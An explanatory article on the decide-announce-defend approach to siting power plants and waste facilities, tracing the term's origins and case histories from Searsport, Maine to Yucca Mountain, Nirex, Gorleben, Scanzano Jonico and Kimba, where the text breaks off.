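# Decide-Announce-Defend Siting and Consultation After the Decision

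## What is decide-announce-defend?

Decide-announce-defend is a way of choosing sites for power plants, waste facilities and other large projects that few people want near their homes, even though most want them built somewhere. The developer, a company or government agency, picks a site in private, announces it, and then defends the choice against objections. There are usually public meetings and hearings, sometimes a great many, but only after the developer has chosen the site.

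Siting means choosing a location for a facility and winning approval to build it there. It includes the engineers' search for a location and the permits, lawsuits and local politics that follow. The host community is the people and local governments at the chosen place, though O'Hare (2011) pointed out in *Nuclear Waste Facility Siting and Local Opposition*, a paper for a US commission on nuclear waste, that "local" can mean the site's immediate neighbors or the residents of a whole state. Where the boundary is drawn matters because a plant's taxes often go to one town while its traffic and pollution cross the town line.

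Consultation means asking affected people for their views while keeping the power to decide, so a town that is only consulted cannot refuse a site. Consent-based siting, a later alternative, adds the power to refuse. A decision is settled if its maker will not change it whatever the consultation brings up, though a developer may still drop a settled site because a lender withdraws or a regulator rejects it. A settled decision is also different from an announced one, since a company can make up its mind months before it tells anyone, or announce a site that it would still give up for a good enough reason.

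### Where the name comes from

The phrase goes back to Dennis Ducsik, who completed a doctoral dissertation in civil engineering, *Electricity Planning and the Environment*, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in January 1978. It reached more readers through *Facility Siting and Public Opposition* (O'Hare, Bacow and Sanderson, 1983), which grew out of MIT research on energy projects in New England. The book credits Ducsik with the name and describes the process stage by stage. By 1991, the term was common among planners. *Changing perspectives on the facility siting process* (Laws and Susskind, 1991) cites both works and describes decide-announce-defend as the most common way for agencies to respond to pressure on time and money. Some people now add "abandon" to the name, and ASSET's short guide, *Decide announce defend (DAD)*, notes that the approach sometimes ends as decide-announce-defend-abandon.

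Ducsik later collected attempts at alternatives to decide-announce-defend in *Public Involvement In Energy Facility Planning* (Ducsik, 1987), a book sympathetic to openness. Its detailed case studies include two electric utilities that tried "open" siting of power plants. According to the chapter titles, Northern States Power's experience was successful and Northeast Utilities' was unsuccessful.

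The practice is older than the name, but the "defend" step came later than the others. *Collaboration-Based Siting for Management of Spent Nuclear Fuel in the United States* (Krahn, Greenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes American industry before the 1970s as working by "announce and build". Companies looked for the cheapest location, reached agreements with local leaders and started construction. Then Congress passed several environmental laws, including the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires a detailed written study of the effects of major federal actions. People near a proposed nuclear plant could now read that study at the library or city hall and make a brief statement at a licensing hearing. Officials acted on some of what they heard, for example by changing evacuation guidelines and their estimates of how many people could safely live nearby. The hearings were a real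 reform, but they still came after the site had been chosen, and no state or community could veto it.

### The process, stage by stage

In O'Hare and colleagues' account, the developer first makes a series of technical choices with engineers, market analysts and lawyers. It typically talks to neither the local government nor the people who will live next to the facility. Most developers lack eminent domain, the legal power to force an owner to sell, so they keep their plans quiet until they have bought options on the land (rights to buy it later on agreed terms). By then, the developer also has initial environmental reports and one site that it considers best.

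Next it announces the technology and the site as a package. It may mention alternatives, but these often seem to be included to give the appearance of a choice. O'Hare and colleagues describe a single firm decision "camouflaged behind impossible alternatives".

The developer applies for its local, state and federal permits only then, and the public gets its first chance to speak. The licensing proceeding decides whether to approve a well-defined proposal, so a resident who would accept a smaller plant, or the same plant ten miles away, finds that the hearing doesn't address those alternatives. Opponents are left with the power to delay or block the project, which they use by demanding more studies, asking for further hearings and appealing each permit. O'Hare and colleagues expect this behavior from people who had no earlier way to influence the project.

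Developers often feel cheated too. They may have briefed an enthusiastic mayor, then faced opponents nobody had mentioned, often from the next town. They may also have published everything the law required, but that information tends to arrive after people have formed their opinions, when it changes few minds. Laws and Susskind add that the legally required impact assessments are typically rationalizations of a choice already made, since agencies tend to start them only once they have a favorite site.

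O'Hare and colleagues drew this pattern from a wide range of case histories, but they chose the three they tell in full to show conflict and failure. The pattern therefore describes well how siting disputes of the 1970s went wrong. It doesn't provide a failure rate, because projects that went through the same steps and met little resistance are mostly missing. The book does include one such project, which is the reason Searsport tried.

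### Searsport, Maine

In 1972 the Maine Yankee nuclear plant began operating at Wiscasset, a town on the Maine coast. It met only minor opposition, and Wiscasset's property tax revenue rose almost sevenfold. Searsport, on Penobscot Bay, wanted the same. It had few tourists or summer residents to tax, and by 1977 its unemployment rate was 21%. The town also included Sears Island, 941 acres of uninhabited woods and wetland next to deep water. A railroad company owned the whole island.

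O'Hare and colleagues describe Central Maine Power's search for a second nuclear site after Maine Yankee. In midsummer 1974, Searsport changed the zoning of Sears Island to suit the project. Two weeks later the company began building a meteorological tower there. It also took options on property and improved the roads. In August it announced the island as its preferred site for a 1,200-megawatt reactor.

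Its news releases were inconsistent, though, and left some readers thinking that the island was the preferred site and others that it was one of five alternatives. According to O'Hare and colleagues, the company denied having a preference until public embarrassment forced it to stop, and by then it was obvious that Sears Island had been the choice all along. The book does not make clear when the denials came relative to the August announcement, so it is hard to say how long the confusion lasted or how much of it the company intended. Many residents of the town and the region felt deceived.

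The order in which people found out made this worse. The company spoke to town officials only after its investigations had led it to the island. It did not volunteer its plans to state officials, so they had no good answers when citizens called. In the autumn it began sending a representative to Searsport every week, and in January 1975 it opened an information office there. By then most people had taken a side. The company had broken no rule, and it believed it had been open throughout.

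Searsport itself was mostly in favor. Residents backed one of the nuclear plans by 532 votes to 182, according to a Bangor Daily News (2024) history of the island's failed projects. The opposition was in surrounding communities, which would get none of the tax revenue. Searsport's voters agreed to host the plant, but if the host community includes everyone around the bay, who were never asked as a group, its agreement was much less certain.

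The plant was never built, but the reason had a lot to do with geology. There was a fault under the island, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal licensing body, had a rule about faults capable of causing earthquakes. Central Maine Power asked for a change in the definition. The commission's staff said informally that faults of the Sears Island kind would not count, two years went by without a ruling, and the company cancelled. It had put eight million dollars into the site and hoped to recover about half by building a coal plant there instead. (The state's utilities commission turned that down in 1979 as unnecessary.)

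O'Hare and colleagues think public controversy helped to slow the ruling. Their evidence, which is suggestive at best, is the ruling's timing and content and the fact that an opposition group filed the only negative comment on the company's request. The Bangor Daily News attributes the cancellation to the geological fault alone. Searsport is good evidence of how a concealed choice looks from outside and the distrust it produces, but weak evidence that concealment caused the cancellation, since a candid company would have had the same fault under its reactor.

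### How to tell that a decision is settled

People outside a company cannot see its intentions, so they have to judge them by its conduct, as the residents around Sears Island did. The case suggests four things to look for.

Spending is the most visible sign that a developer has already chosen a site, but it is easy to read too much into it. Some spending, such as on a weather tower, is how a developer finds out whether a site will work at all. Central Maine Power revealed its choice by spending this kind of money on Sears Island while describing the island as one of five candidates. Towers on all five would have suggested a real comparison.

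Buying the land is also a sign that the developer has already chosen the site. An option to buy is a weaker sign, because the developer can walk away and lose only the price of the option. It is a stronger sign when the developer holds options in only one place.

An alternative site is live if the developer has studied it well enough to build there and would be willing to, which excludes sites listed without any fieldwork.

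The last sign is that the developer never says what would make it change course. Central Maine Power explained why it liked Sears Island: good access, industrial surroundings, friendly officials and one owner to deal with. Nothing in O'Hare and colleagues' account suggests that it ever told the public what finding would make it choose another site. This is probably the most useful of the four signs, because a developer with an open mind may still have spent money and optioned land, but it should be able to say what would change its mind. It is also the easiest sign to check, since anyone at a public meeting can ask.

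A decision can also be only partly settled. At Seabrook, New Hampshire, another of the book's cases, the utility responded to objections by agreeing to discharge its reactors' cooling water a mile offshore, but it would not reconsider the site.

Official statements are a poor guide here, as a dispute over a power plant at Vlora, in Albania, shows. The dispute went to the Compliance Committee of the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on public access to environmental information, decisions and courts. According to the committee's *Draft Findings and Recommendations* (2007), consultants recommended Vlora in early June 2002, and the energy ministry and the state power company approved the recommendation on June 21. The first public meeting in Vlora took place on October 31. In February 2003 a national council chaired by the prime minister confirmed the construction site, with immediate effect. Yet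 in November 2005 the government told the committee that it had made no final decision and that there was therefore nothing to challenge in court.

This may have been true in a narrow sense, since nobody had yet issued an environmental permit. The World Bank, one of the project's lenders, also maintained that the consultations had taken public input into account. But the site had been fixed for more than two years, and it was a large part of what people objected to. An energy official had told a public meeting in 2003 that the consultants had not sought the local government's views when choosing it, for reasons of "confidence and prudence".

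Under the Aarhus Convention, the public should take part early, when all options are open. In its text on the Albanian case, UNECE (2008), the United Nations commission that hosts the treaty, called for notice to the public "when options are open, not when decisions are already made". The point has come up often enough that *Case Law of the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee 2004-2025* (Schneider and Andrusevych, 2026) has a heading for it, and another for public participation that began after construction had started or finished.

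### Three practices that look alike

People often run together three things that a developer can do with a choice it has made.

An organisation that has made a final decision can announce it and say that it is final. Residents may think the decision unjust, and they may sue, but nobody gives up an evening for a consultation that can't change it. ASSET reports that decide-announce-defend is well regarded in emergencies because it is quick. That is an argument for announcing the decision alone, since speed is no reason to hold a consultation as well.

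There is nothing wrong with consulting on a preferred option that may still change, and consulting without a proposal has its own problems. EP Groningen, an environmental psychology group in the Netherlands, notes that people may not yet be motivated to take part while plans are early and abstract. In 2024, Maine openly named part of Sears Island as its "preferred site" for a port to serve floating offshore wind turbines, after a public process that considered locations in Searsport, Eastport and Portland (State of Maine, 2024). Fifty years earlier, people had to infer the preference for the island from a weather tower. But calling the site "preferred" did not show that the choice was still open. Some environmental groups still wanted the port at Mack Point, the existing terminal across the channel. The signs of whether they had any chance of getting it were the same as before: the money,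 the land, the condition of the alternative, and what the state said would change its mind.

The rest of the siting literature criticizes the practice of consulting on a choice that will not change, which EP Groningen says is commonly called "fake participation". The British Cabinet Office's guidance, *Consultation Principles 2018*, tells departments to consult while a policy is at a formative stage, and not to ask about issues on which "you already have a final view".

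People attending a consultation may be unable to tell whether the choice of site is still open, because the slides and comment forms can be the same either way. If the choice is closed, the people running the consultation may not realize it either. Laws and Susskind observe that the proponents of a facility have usually tried to act responsibly, and that protests can leave them angry or personally offended. An engineer who is sure that the best site has been found can sincerely hold hearings to explain the choice without considering moving the plant.

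## Why do developers and governments decide before they consult?

The simplest reason is the price of land. Once landowners know that a company needs a particular stretch of coast, the last one to sell can ask almost any price. Most developers cannot force a sale, so they buy their options quietly. The National Academies' *Discussion and Conclusions*, a chapter from a review of New York's failed search for a radioactive waste site, notes that speculators can also raise the cost of real estate from the first rumors of a project.

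### The case for deciding first

Secrecy also saves money on studies. To offer the public five real alternatives, a developer has to buy options on land and pay for fieldwork in five places, even though it will build in only one. It may also lose the other four, which it might have wanted for later projects. O'Hare and colleagues describe a Massachusetts report that named three locations well suited to hazardous waste disposal, after which the state legislature immediately banned such disposal at all three.

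Agreeing on the selection criteria in public before drawing the map doesn't avoid the problem. Officials tried this when they were looking for a chemical landfill site in the Delaware River Basin. The criteria left a narrow strip of suitable soil roughly alongside the New Jersey Turnpike, and the people who lived there began to propose new criteria that would exclude parts of it.

Early consultation also tends to reach few people. O'Hare, then a Massachusetts state official, recalls a meeting where staff had planned broadcast announcements, door-to-door leaflets and school lessons about hazardous waste. Then someone asked how many minutes a year an average citizen would give to the subject, and they realized the answer was less than ten. A developer could reasonably conclude there is little point in consulting until people have a definite proposal to react to.

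Engineers also decide first because they see siting as a technical problem. They expect to settle design disagreements among themselves with a few hours of calculation, and O'Hare and colleagues think this leads them to expect that the public will accept a sufficiently thorough study. But the best site for a region can still be bad for the people next to it. O'Hare once made a related mistake. When a man at a public meeting asked whether a proposed waste plant was safe, O'Hare asked him whether he smoked and what he meant by "safe", which infuriated the man and many of his neighbors. O'Hare later decided that the man had really been asking whether a decent person would raise children near the plant, and that his own answer should have been yes.

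The most serious argument for deciding first is that open meetings will be full of neighbors, who may have much more at stake than the people who would benefit. O'Hare and colleagues consider an electricity customer who would save $10 a year if a new plant went ahead. At an interest rate of 10 percent, that saving is worth about $100 today, while a neighbor may be worried about the value of a house. If every town can refuse, a region may go without something that most of its residents want. Lesbirel (2007) points out that when a siting attempt fails, other communities may be worse off. Thirteen attempts to build an oil refinery in New England failed in about ten years, though some of them may have deserved to fail.

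This is a good argument for letting someone overrule a town, but a weaker one for choosing the site before consulting the town, since a government can listen first and overrule later.

### Wiscasset, 1966 to 1972

Deciding first had also worked. In 1966 Central Maine Power and several other utilities formed the Maine Yankee Atomic Power Company, and six years later they had a working nuclear plant at Wiscasset. According to Maine: Encyclopedia's *Nuclear Power, Maine Yankee* (2012), it cost $231 million, and the site's attractions were all engineering ones: water, transport links, excellent bedrock and closeness to the power's users. The one opposition group that O'Hare and colleagues mention wanted stricter regulation of the plant's operation and did not try to stop the plant. The plant came to pay almost 95 percent of the town's property tax.

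It is hard to say how much of this success was due to the method. Segal, a historian of technology, describes the site as an 800-acre tract six miles from the center of town, which probably meant few close neighbors. The company also chose the site before the National Environmental Policy Act gave opponents new grounds to sue. O'Hare thinks governments could decide first under the pressure of war, or where a project brought jobs in hard times, but that the approach largely stopped working in the turmoil of the 1960s and 1970s. Still, in 1974 Central Maine Power had a recent success to copy. It used Wiscasset as its model at Searsport and offered residents tours of the working plant.

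### How the rules encourage it

The law gives developers little reason to consult early, even if they want to. A licensing body typically approves or rejects one finished proposal, so the developer has to settle its plans before applying. In the 1970s, a utility had to invest heavily in one site and commit to a technology before it applied to build a nuclear plant. Otherwise it risked losing its place in line for equipment and not having the power when it expected to need it.

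Environmental review usually came too late to force earlier consultation. Shmueli (1979), in an MIT master's thesis, *A New Process for Energy Facility Siting*, observed that by then the company had acquired the land and felt that its work was nearly complete, which put residents who objected in the position of "spoilers". The law required developers to discuss alternatives, but the authorities might recommend a good one, so O'Hare and colleagues think developers had reason to list poor ones, or "dogs".

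The number of permits a project needs also makes late changes expensive. By Shmueli's count, the Pilgrim 1 nuclear plant in Massachusetts needed 46 permits or approvals from 17 federal, state and local bodies. A company that changed sites after the first hearing might have to restart many of these applications.

Preemption, in which a higher level of government takes away a lower one's power to refuse a project, removes another reason to ask first. Illinois had preempted local control of hazardous waste sites when Earthline opened a landfill at Wilsonville in November 1976. The company did not need the village's agreement, though it had written to village officials and several residents about a facility for "industrial residues" and held an open house on opening day. The following April, residents read in the newspaper that the landfill would receive soil contaminated with PCBs, a group of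 toxic industrial chemicals. An armed crowd gathered to stop the trucks, and the village sued. In August 1978 a court ordered the company to close the landfill and remove the waste. While the company was appealing, the village dug a trench across the access road, which it called culvert repair.

Preemption can make deciding first look safer than it is. Wilsonville had no legal right to refuse the landfill but closed it anyway. State officials with the power to override a town also tend not to use it. In 1983, O'Hare and colleagues knew of no case in which a state had explicitly tried. Developers still prefer to deal with states. In the *Survey of Utility-Scale Wind and Solar Developers Report* (Nilson, Hoen and Rand, 2024), 75 percent of solar respondents and 78 percent of wind respondents thought a state authority was more likely than a local one to approve a large project.

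Deadlines can have a similar effect on a public body. New York created a commission to find a site for low-level radioactive waste. Federal and state law gave it 19 months to identify and study one, with severe penalties for delay. In that time it also had to screen the whole state, get its study plans reviewed and hold public meetings.

The commission published draft plans early and asked for comments, but few people responded, probably because they saw no connection to their own towns. It met little opposition while it was only ruling land out. When it began picking places, it made critical decisions without adequate formal public review, including one to drop candidate areas on the staff's judgment. As opposition grew, the commission continued with its procedures without stopping to find out what people objected to. The governor halted the process in 1990 and the legislature ended it in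 1995. By then the state had spent eight years and $55.2 million, and the commission had not been able to get a vehicle onto any of the sites.

The National Academies committee called the schedule a significant cause of the failure, but it blamed the commission's own work at least as much. The scoring system favored areas with little data, and the commission never wrote a strategic plan. Some opponents also said they would not accept any site. A longer deadline would have made proper consultation possible but might not have produced a site.

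### An invented example

In a made-up example, telling the public early costs a developer $10 million for more expensive land and extra studies, and always prevents organized opposition. If the developer decides first, it saves the $10 million but risks a fight that would cost $50 million.

| Chance of organized opposition | Expected cost of deciding first | Cost of early disclosure |
|---|---|---|
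| 10% | $5 million | $10 million |
| 20% | $10 million | $10 million |
| 50% | $25 million | $10 million |

Deciding first costs less than disclosing early if the chance of a fight without early disclosure is below 20 percent, and more if it is above. This break-even point depends heavily on how well early disclosure works. If disclosure only halves the chance of a fight, the break-even point rises to 40 percent. At 50 percent, a developer who discloses early then expects to pay $22.5 million, not much less than the $25 million expected from deciding first.

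A company could easily miss a rise in the chance of opposition from 10 percent to 50 percent. It may build a large plant only once in several years, and if the next one meets no opposition, which is as likely as not, the old method will seem to work. A manager who discloses early is certain to spend the $10 million but can never show that doing so prevented a fight.

Something similar may be happening in wind and solar power. Nilson, Rand and colleagues (2024), in *Halfway up the ladder*, surveyed 123 people at American wind and solar developers. Most said they typically wait to announce a project until they have secured enough land (78 percent of solar respondents and 67 percent of wind respondents). Yet about three quarters of each group thought more community engagement makes cancellations less likely. When asked what they would have done differently on their latest cancelled project,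 respondents most often said they would have started engaging earlier.

Developers may still have good reasons to wait. The trade publication Utility Dive attributes the practice partly to an expectation that thorough engagement lengthens timelines. One respondent described a project that had been open with the community for about three years before applying for a permit. Opponents used the time to organize, start recalls of supportive officials and win new zoning restrictions. Only 28 percent of solar respondents in the same survey thought it easy to predict opposition before a project becomes public, so it is also hard for developers to know which projects are at risk. The sample probably leans toward people who favor engagement, because the researchers recruited partly from their own webinar lists and only 19 percent of those eligible took part. If so, the industry as a whole may be more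 inclined to wait than the respondents are.

### The residents' choice

Residents can do the same kind of calculation. O'Hare and colleagues draw it as a decision tree for a neighbor who expects to lose 10 units if a plant goes ahead. The other numbers here are invented. Suppose the proposal has a 20 percent chance of failing if the neighbor sends in moderate comments and a 40 percent chance if the neighbor fights it, which uses 1 unit of time and money. Commenting leaves an expected loss of 8, while fighting leaves an expected loss of 6 plus the 1 unit spent, or 7 in total, so the neighbor should fight.

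Now suppose the terms can change, and a moderate comment would get the plant moved back from the houses, which halves the loss to 5. The expected loss from commenting falls to 4, so the neighbor should comment, despite disliking the original plan as much as before. But if the developer will not change its terms, moderate comments gain nothing, and the neighbor can only try to delay the project.

Opponents have power over a developer if they can delay its project, because inflation and interest payments raise its costs while it waits. In the wind and solar survey, opposition delayed solar projects by an average of about 11 months and wind projects by about 14. Shmueli noted that the law gave almost everyone the right to sue but required neither side to negotiate. Companies that expect to win despite objections and opponents who expect to win in court both have little reason to bargain.

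Each side's conduct then confirms what the other already believed. A developer that meets total opposition may conclude that announcing earlier would only have given opponents more time. The National Academies committee borrows the phrase "spiral of stereotypes" to describe what happens when the two sides stop talking to each other but keep talking about each other.

### "Not in my backyard"

Many developers explain opposition more simply, as selfishness. In their view, opponents want the electricity or the waste disposal but expect someone else to live beside it. O'Hare traces the phrase "not in my backyard" to a 1980 newspaper article, though he had published an article called "Not on My Block, You Don't" in 1977. He applies the term only when a project's total benefits exceed its costs, including the costs to neighbors. Opposing a project that fails that test is sensible. So anyone who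 uses the label assumes that the project is worth building, which is often what the dispute is about.

Some evidence supports the selfishness account. In the three Massachusetts communities that got the legislature to keep hazardous waste plants out, only a tiny minority of citizens opposed processing such waste in a suitable plant anywhere. Residents along the New Jersey Turnpike also seemed to be trying to send a landfill somewhere else.

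Bob Dunning, a carpenter and siting activist, disputed the label in *Siting new disposal facilities in Maine in the 1990s* (Huber, Meagher and colleagues, 1992). He wrote that neighborhood activists almost never try to push a facility onto another community, and that towns on the same list of candidates tend to sympathize and cooperate with each other. He thought Maine's legislature and governor's office had shown more of the attitude than any town when they argued that Maine was unsuitable for radioactive waste. Dunning was describing his own side, so "almost never" may be generous. But he did not oppose everything, and he believed that a low-level waste site could win the 60 percent local vote that Maine law required. He said that hardly anyone else in the state would say so publicly.

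O'Hare and colleagues think that opponents and developers both look after their own interests, and that neither side is being irrational. Their account explains why people's reactions vary better than selfishness does. Wiscasset accepted a reactor that paid most of the town's taxes, and at Searsport the opposition came from surrounding towns that would have received none of the revenue. If residents simply refused to live near such facilities, the host towns should have objected most.

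The account has had less independent testing than the number of writers who share it might suggest, because Shmueli worked as a research assistant on O'Hare and colleagues' project, and O'Hare and Bacow advised her thesis. The account also fits neighbors better than people who oppose a technology everywhere. An opponent of nuclear power who sues to make reactors too expensive to build is acting reasonably, but has no use for a better offer about one site.

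## What happened when nuclear waste sites were chosen this way?

Governments have been looking for places to put radioactive waste since the 1950s, and many began by choosing a site themselves. The most dangerous material is spent reactor fuel and the high-level waste left from reprocessing that fuel or making weapons. The usual plan is to bury it in a geological repository, a set of tunnels hundreds of meters down in stable rock. No country has one in operation, according to *Nuclear Waste Storage Sites In The United States*, a Congressional Research Service brief (Larson, 2026). Low-level waste, such as contaminated clothing and tools, is much less dangerous, but plans to bury it have often met the same reaction.

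### Yucca Mountain, Nevada

The American search started with the Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982, which was supposed to prevent an imposed choice. The act required the Department of Energy to compare several sites before recommending one to the president. The host state could veto the choice, but Congress could override the veto by a vote of both houses. Payne, in *Principles for siting a nuclear waste repository*, calls this override "an arguably fatal flaw". By 1986 the department had cut its initial nine candidates to three: Yucca Mountain, a ridge about 100 miles northwest of Las Vegas; Hanford in Washington State, where the government made plutonium; and Deaf Smith County in Texas.

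In December 1987, without waiting for the comparison, senior members of the House and Senate met behind closed doors to settle a budget bill and agreed that the department should study only Yucca Mountain. Nobody from Nevada was present. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Twenty-five years later, 'Screw Nevada' bill elicits strong feelings* reports that lawmakers from Texas and Washington got their own states taken off the list. According to The Nevada Independent's *From 1987 to 2018, not much changed in Yucca Mountain politics*, the plan's sponsor, Senator J. Bennett Johnston of Louisiana, had once declared that his state would never store nuclear waste.

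Representative Al Swift of Washington was glad to see Hanford spared but called the deal "brutal", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nevada May Get Nuclear Waste Dump* (1987). If Nevada gave up its veto and signed an agreement to host the repository, the bill would pay the state $10 million a year, and more once the repository opened. Nevada's governor said the deal confirmed that the government had "pre-selected" the state.

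After 1987, the Department of Energy still had to find out whether Yucca Mountain was suitable, and the energy secretary could have decided that it was not. But he could no longer recommend another site instead, because Congress had ordered work everywhere else to stop.

Yucca Mountain may well have been the best of the candidates. The Department of Energy's *Recommendation by the Secretary of Energy* (2002) notes that the department ranked it first in 1986, a year before the deal. The department was defending its choice in the report, but the ranking was real. Nevada objected that the area is seismically active and that water moves through the rock toward a farming valley. The state might have fought just as hard if an open comparison had led to the same site. Because Congress stopped the comparison, supporters could never show that Yucca Mountain would have won it.

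Extensive consultation followed. Between 1995 and 2001 the department held 126 hearings with a court reporter present. It received more than 17,000 comments in the final rounds, and 49,073 people visited the site. Energy Secretary Spencer Abraham concluded that the opportunities to comment "met any procedural measure of fairness".

The Las Vegas Sun's *Abraham* describes a December 2001 hearing attended by Energy Secretary Spencer Abraham, the last of more than 50 in Nevada that year. Abraham gave the state's leaders almost no notice that he was coming. He told the audience that he had not made a decision and that their comments would be "a critical part of the review". He spoke for about ten minutes and took no questions from the public. By an informal count, two thirds of the attendees worked for his department or represented nuclear interests. A Nevada congresswoman called the hearing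 "a sham". At a larger hearing in September, six of the first nine speakers came from the nuclear industry, and members of the public had to wait until 10 p.m. to speak. Polls at the time showed that more than 80 percent of Nevadans opposed the repository.

Abraham recommended the site two months later. He may have been sincere when he said he was undecided, and he did have a real question to answer about safety. But most of the audience wanted to know why the waste should come to Nevada at all. Congress had settled that 14 years earlier, so the number of hearings doesn't answer their complaint.

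Nevada vetoed the site in April 2002, and Congress overrode the veto by July. The state kept fighting in court, and in 2004 it won a ruling that the government's 10,000-year radiation standard was too short. In 1987 Nevada senator Harry Reid had been in the Senate for less than a year and, by his own account, "didn't much know what was going on", but as he gained seniority and power he cut the project's budgets and placed allies in key jobs. In 2008 he supported Barack Obama's presidential campaign after Obama promised to stop the project. Obama's administration moved to withdraw the license application in 2010.

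It gave no technical reason, Greeves, Voss and Stoll (2015) note in *The Root Causes of Siting Failures in Nuclear Waste Management*. In 2013, a court ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to resume its review. The commission's staff then found that the repository would meet all applicable standards, though the department still lacked some of the land and water rights.

The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy* (2026) reports that Yucca Mountain is still the only site the law allows for a permanent repository, but Congress has provided no new money for it since fiscal year 2010. The first Trump administration asked for funds three times without success. Nevada has wanted the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to reopen the licensing case so that the state could challenge the application and defeat it. The Nevada Agency for Nuclear Projects criticized the commission for not reopening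 the case.

In 1987 a department spokesman expected studying Yucca Mountain to cost between $500 million and $1 billion. By 2011 the government had spent more than $15 billion on research there, according to the Washington Examiner's *Why Trump is now looking beyond Yucca Mountain for storing nuclear waste* (2026). It has also paid $12.2 billion to utilities and other reactor owners because it promised to take their spent fuel and has nowhere to put it. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Waste Disposal* (2025) requests $12 million for a program whose tasks include guarding and maintaining the site.

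In 2026 the second Trump administration began urging Congress to turn to states willing to host waste. Nevada's senators introduced a bill to rule out Yucca Mountain permanently (Portuondo 2026, *Nevada senators re-up Yucca Mountain repeal*), and House Democrats from the state revived a similar one (Boger 2026, *Dems look to repeal Yucca Mountain as Trump admin shifts nuclear hopes*).

### Nirex in Britain

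Britain's nuclear industry set up Nirex in 1982 to find sites for low-level and intermediate-level waste. Intermediate-level waste is more radioactive than low-level waste but gives off little heat. In October 1983 Nirex announced that it would investigate Elstow, in Bedfordshire, and a disused mine at Billingham, in north-east England. Greeves and colleagues call this announcement and those that followed "classic examples" of decide-announce-defend.

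The government gave up Billingham in 1985, after the chemical company that owned the mine turned against the plan. The next year Nirex added Bradwell, Fulbeck and South Killingholme, all in eastern England. Residents blocked the roads to keep drilling crews out. In May 1987, six weeks before a general election, the government abandoned all four remaining sites, which were all in constituencies held by the governing Conservative party, saying that shallow burial would save little money compared with a deep repository.

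Nirex then looked for a deep site. It published a discussion document and invited comments on the general approach, but chose the places itself. It picked two areas that already had nuclear plants, Dounreay in northern Scotland and Sellafield in Cumbria. In 1991 it dropped Dounreay because most of the waste was already at Sellafield and transport would cost less.

In 1994 Nirex applied for permission to build an underground laboratory near Sellafield to study the rock. Opponents called it a Trojan horse for the repository. Cumbria County Council refused permission, Nirex appealed, and a public inquiry followed in 1995 and 1996. Like the hearings in Nevada, the inquiry took place after the site had been chosen, but unlike them, it required Nirex to defend its science in front of an inspector and could end in the project's rejection. In March 1997 the environment secretary rejected the appeal,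 again about six weeks before a general election.

According to Greeves and colleagues, one reason for the refusal was that Nirex had not selected the site transparently. It did not publish its shortlist from the 1980s until 2005. The inspector also had scientific objections. Nirex was relying partly on chemistry to hold the radioactive material in place, and the inspector called this method "new and untried". A more open search might have led Nirex to a different site, but it would not by itself have made the chemistry more certain.

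Some of Nirex's staff later accepted part of the criticism. In *Concepts That Could Aid a Site Selection Process*, a working paper for Nirex, Atherton, Hooper and Mathieson (2000) wrote that a history of inadequate public involvement had contributed to the failure of British policy. They also described one view of the failure in Cumbria, which was that the country had assumed Cumbria would take the repository in return for the continued prosperity of its nuclear industry, though nobody had openly acknowledged this bargain and most local people had not accepted it. A government agency absorbed Nirex in 2007. Britain still has no deep repository and is now looking for a willing community.

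### Gorleben, Germany

In February 1977 Ernst Albrecht, the premier of Lower Saxony, named Gorleben as the site for a huge nuclear center, with a plant for reprocessing spent fuel and a repository in the salt formation underneath. The village was in a thinly populated district beside the East German border. The industry had been studying three other salt formations in the state, and Gorleben was a late addition. Critics have argued ever since that Albrecht chose it for political and economic reasons.

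The main consultation came two years later, in the spring of 1979, when the state government held a week of hearings in Hanover. Scientists from several countries who were critical of the plan debated its supporters. Farmers from the Gorleben area drove their tractors to the city, and about 100,000 people demonstrated there. The reactor accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania had happened days before.

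In May, Albrecht announced that the reprocessing plant was not politically achievable, but he kept the plan for the repository. A hearing held after the decision, a very large demonstration and an accident abroad had together changed half of the project. It is hard to say how much the hearing contributed on its own.

Exploration of the salt began in 1979. In 1980 protesters built a village of huts at a drilling site and lived there for 33 days before the police cleared it. In 1983 the federal institute in charge of the work drafted a recommendation to explore other sites as well, then removed it after a meeting with government officials. Germany went on exploring only one site. Nearly 30 years later, members of a parliamentary inquiry disagreed along party lines about whether the officials had applied improper pressure.

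A government of Social Democrats and Greens stopped the work in 2000. It resumed in 2010 and stopped again two years later. In 2013 the main parties agreed to start over with a search of the whole country, in which Gorleben would be judged on the same terms as everywhere else. The federal company running the search eliminated Gorleben in a September 2020 report, partly because the rock above the salt gave too little protection. In that report, the company kept 90 areas under consideration, covering more than half of Germany.

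Germany officially dropped Gorleben for geological reasons, based on the kind of comparison between sites that had been missing in 1977. If that comparison was sound, deciding first led the country to spend decades on a site that an ordinary screening would have ruled out. Some supporters of Gorleben suspected that politics had shaped the result. Germany is still working out which areas would be safe and has not picked a site. A storage hall at Gorleben has held spent fuel above ground since 1995. The fuel arrived in a series of shipments that each needed thousands of police.

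### Scanzano Jonico, Italy

Italy closed its nuclear plants after a referendum in 1987 but kept their waste in temporary stores. On November 13, 2003, Silvio Berlusconi's government approved a decree that put the national repository in a deep layer of salt at Scanzano Jonico, a farming and beach town of about 7,000 people on the southern coast. The government argued that scattered stores were vulnerable to terrorists. A decree of this kind takes effect immediately, and parliament votes on it afterward, so the choice was already law when the public heard about it.

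The government had planned no real consultation, and there was no time for one. Protesters occupied the site and blocked the coastal highway and the railway. On November 23 about 100,000 people marched, some of them from outside the region, which had about 600,000 inhabitants. On November 27, two weeks after approving the decree, the government removed the town's name from it.

Of these cases, Scanzano shows most clearly what stopped the project. Geologists argued in the newspapers about the salt, but nobody could have done new fieldwork in two weeks, and no election or court ruling intervened. The announcement led directly to the protest, and the government gave way to the protesters. The case doesn't show whether people were reacting to the secrecy or to the waste, since they learned of both at the same time. A slower process might have met the same opposition over several years.

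Italy has been cautious since then. In 2023 the government published a list of 51 areas that might be suitable for a national repository, and objections came from many of them. The country still has no repository.

### Kimba, South Australia

The siting process at Kimba seemed voluntary, unlike the one at Scanzano. After failing to put a national waste site at Woomera, in South Australia, and at Muckaty, in the Northern Territory, Australia's federal government invited landowners in 2015 to offer their land. It wanted to bury low-level waste permanently and store intermediate-level waste for some decades. A farmer near Kimba, a small wheat-growing town, offered part of a property called Napandee. In a 2019 ballot, the district's residents and ratepayers supported hosting the facility by 452 votes to 282.

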